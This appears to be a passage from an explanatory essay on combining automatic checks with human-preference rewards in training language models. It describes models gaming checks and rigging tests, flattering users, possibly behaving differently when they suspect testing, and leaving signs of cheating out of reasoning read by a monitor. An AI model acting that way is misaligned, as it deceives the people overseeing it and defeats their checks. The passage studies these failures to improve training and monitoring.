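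This is a large improvement in a behaviour related to gaming a check, since the model has to choose between completing a task and respecting a poorly enforced limit. The tasks were built to tempt the model, so the result doesn't measure how often it cheats in normal use. Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so some of the decline could come from recognising the test. Anthropic says that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

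Penalising a model for cheating could also make the cheating harder to see. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 40 of 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its written reasoning. A penalty on that reasoning could reduce the mentions to 10 while the model still takes all 40 shortcuts.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful for finding faults in an automatic check. Once the monitor's output becomes part of the reward, the model can increase its reward by leaving signs of cheating out of its reasoning. A company that wants to know how often its model cheats therefore needs some evidence that the company doesn't use for training.

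### The case for mixing

Even so, there are good reasons to use both signals. Praising the user doesn't make a wrong answer to a maths problem right, so a reliable automatic check limits how far a model can get by being agreeable. People can judge things that automatic checks miss, such as whether reasoning is readable, whether code is tidy, and whether a fix is complete. METR's maintainers found incomplete fixes among changes that had passed the automatic checks.

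Combining human preferences with automatic checks works best when both apply to the same answer. A maths check gives little protection against flattery in a conversation about someone's career, because that conversation has no correct answer to check against. Likewise, a reward model trained on chats may give little protection against a coding agent that tampers with its tests.

The method of combining preference scores with test results also matters, because a weighted sum can rank failing code above passing code. Suppose one code change fails the tests but gets a preference score of 0.9 because it looks convincing, while another passes but gets 0.2 because it is hard to read. If passing is worth 1 point and the preference score has a weight of 2, the failing change scores 1.8 and the passing change scores 1.4. FrontierCode avoids this by giving zero to any change that fails an essential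 requirement.

That rule works well only if the requirements are sound. A correct change that fails because its author chose a different function name also gets zero, however much maintainers approve of it, whereas a weighted sum would still count their approval. A strict gate therefore suits checks that rarely fail good work, but OpenAI's audits suggest that many existing tests aren't reliable enough. The gate also doesn't stop a model that has rigged the tests to report success, so a person or another check still has to examine how the model passed.

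Company reports give limited evidence about how much these methods help. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o at once, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the new ratings. A controlled comparison would train the same starting model with and without that reward and change nothing else. DeepSeek did this for the language-consistency reward and measured a small drop in performance, but benchmark scores don't show how much more useful the readable version was to people.

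Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking comes closer, because it compared models trained with different remedies and tested them outside the coding tasks. It doesn't compare the usefulness of models trained on checks alone, on preferences alone and on both. A company's finished model can do well on tests and also please its users, but that doesn't show whether the second reward helped, had no effect or did harm that the rest of the training outweighed.
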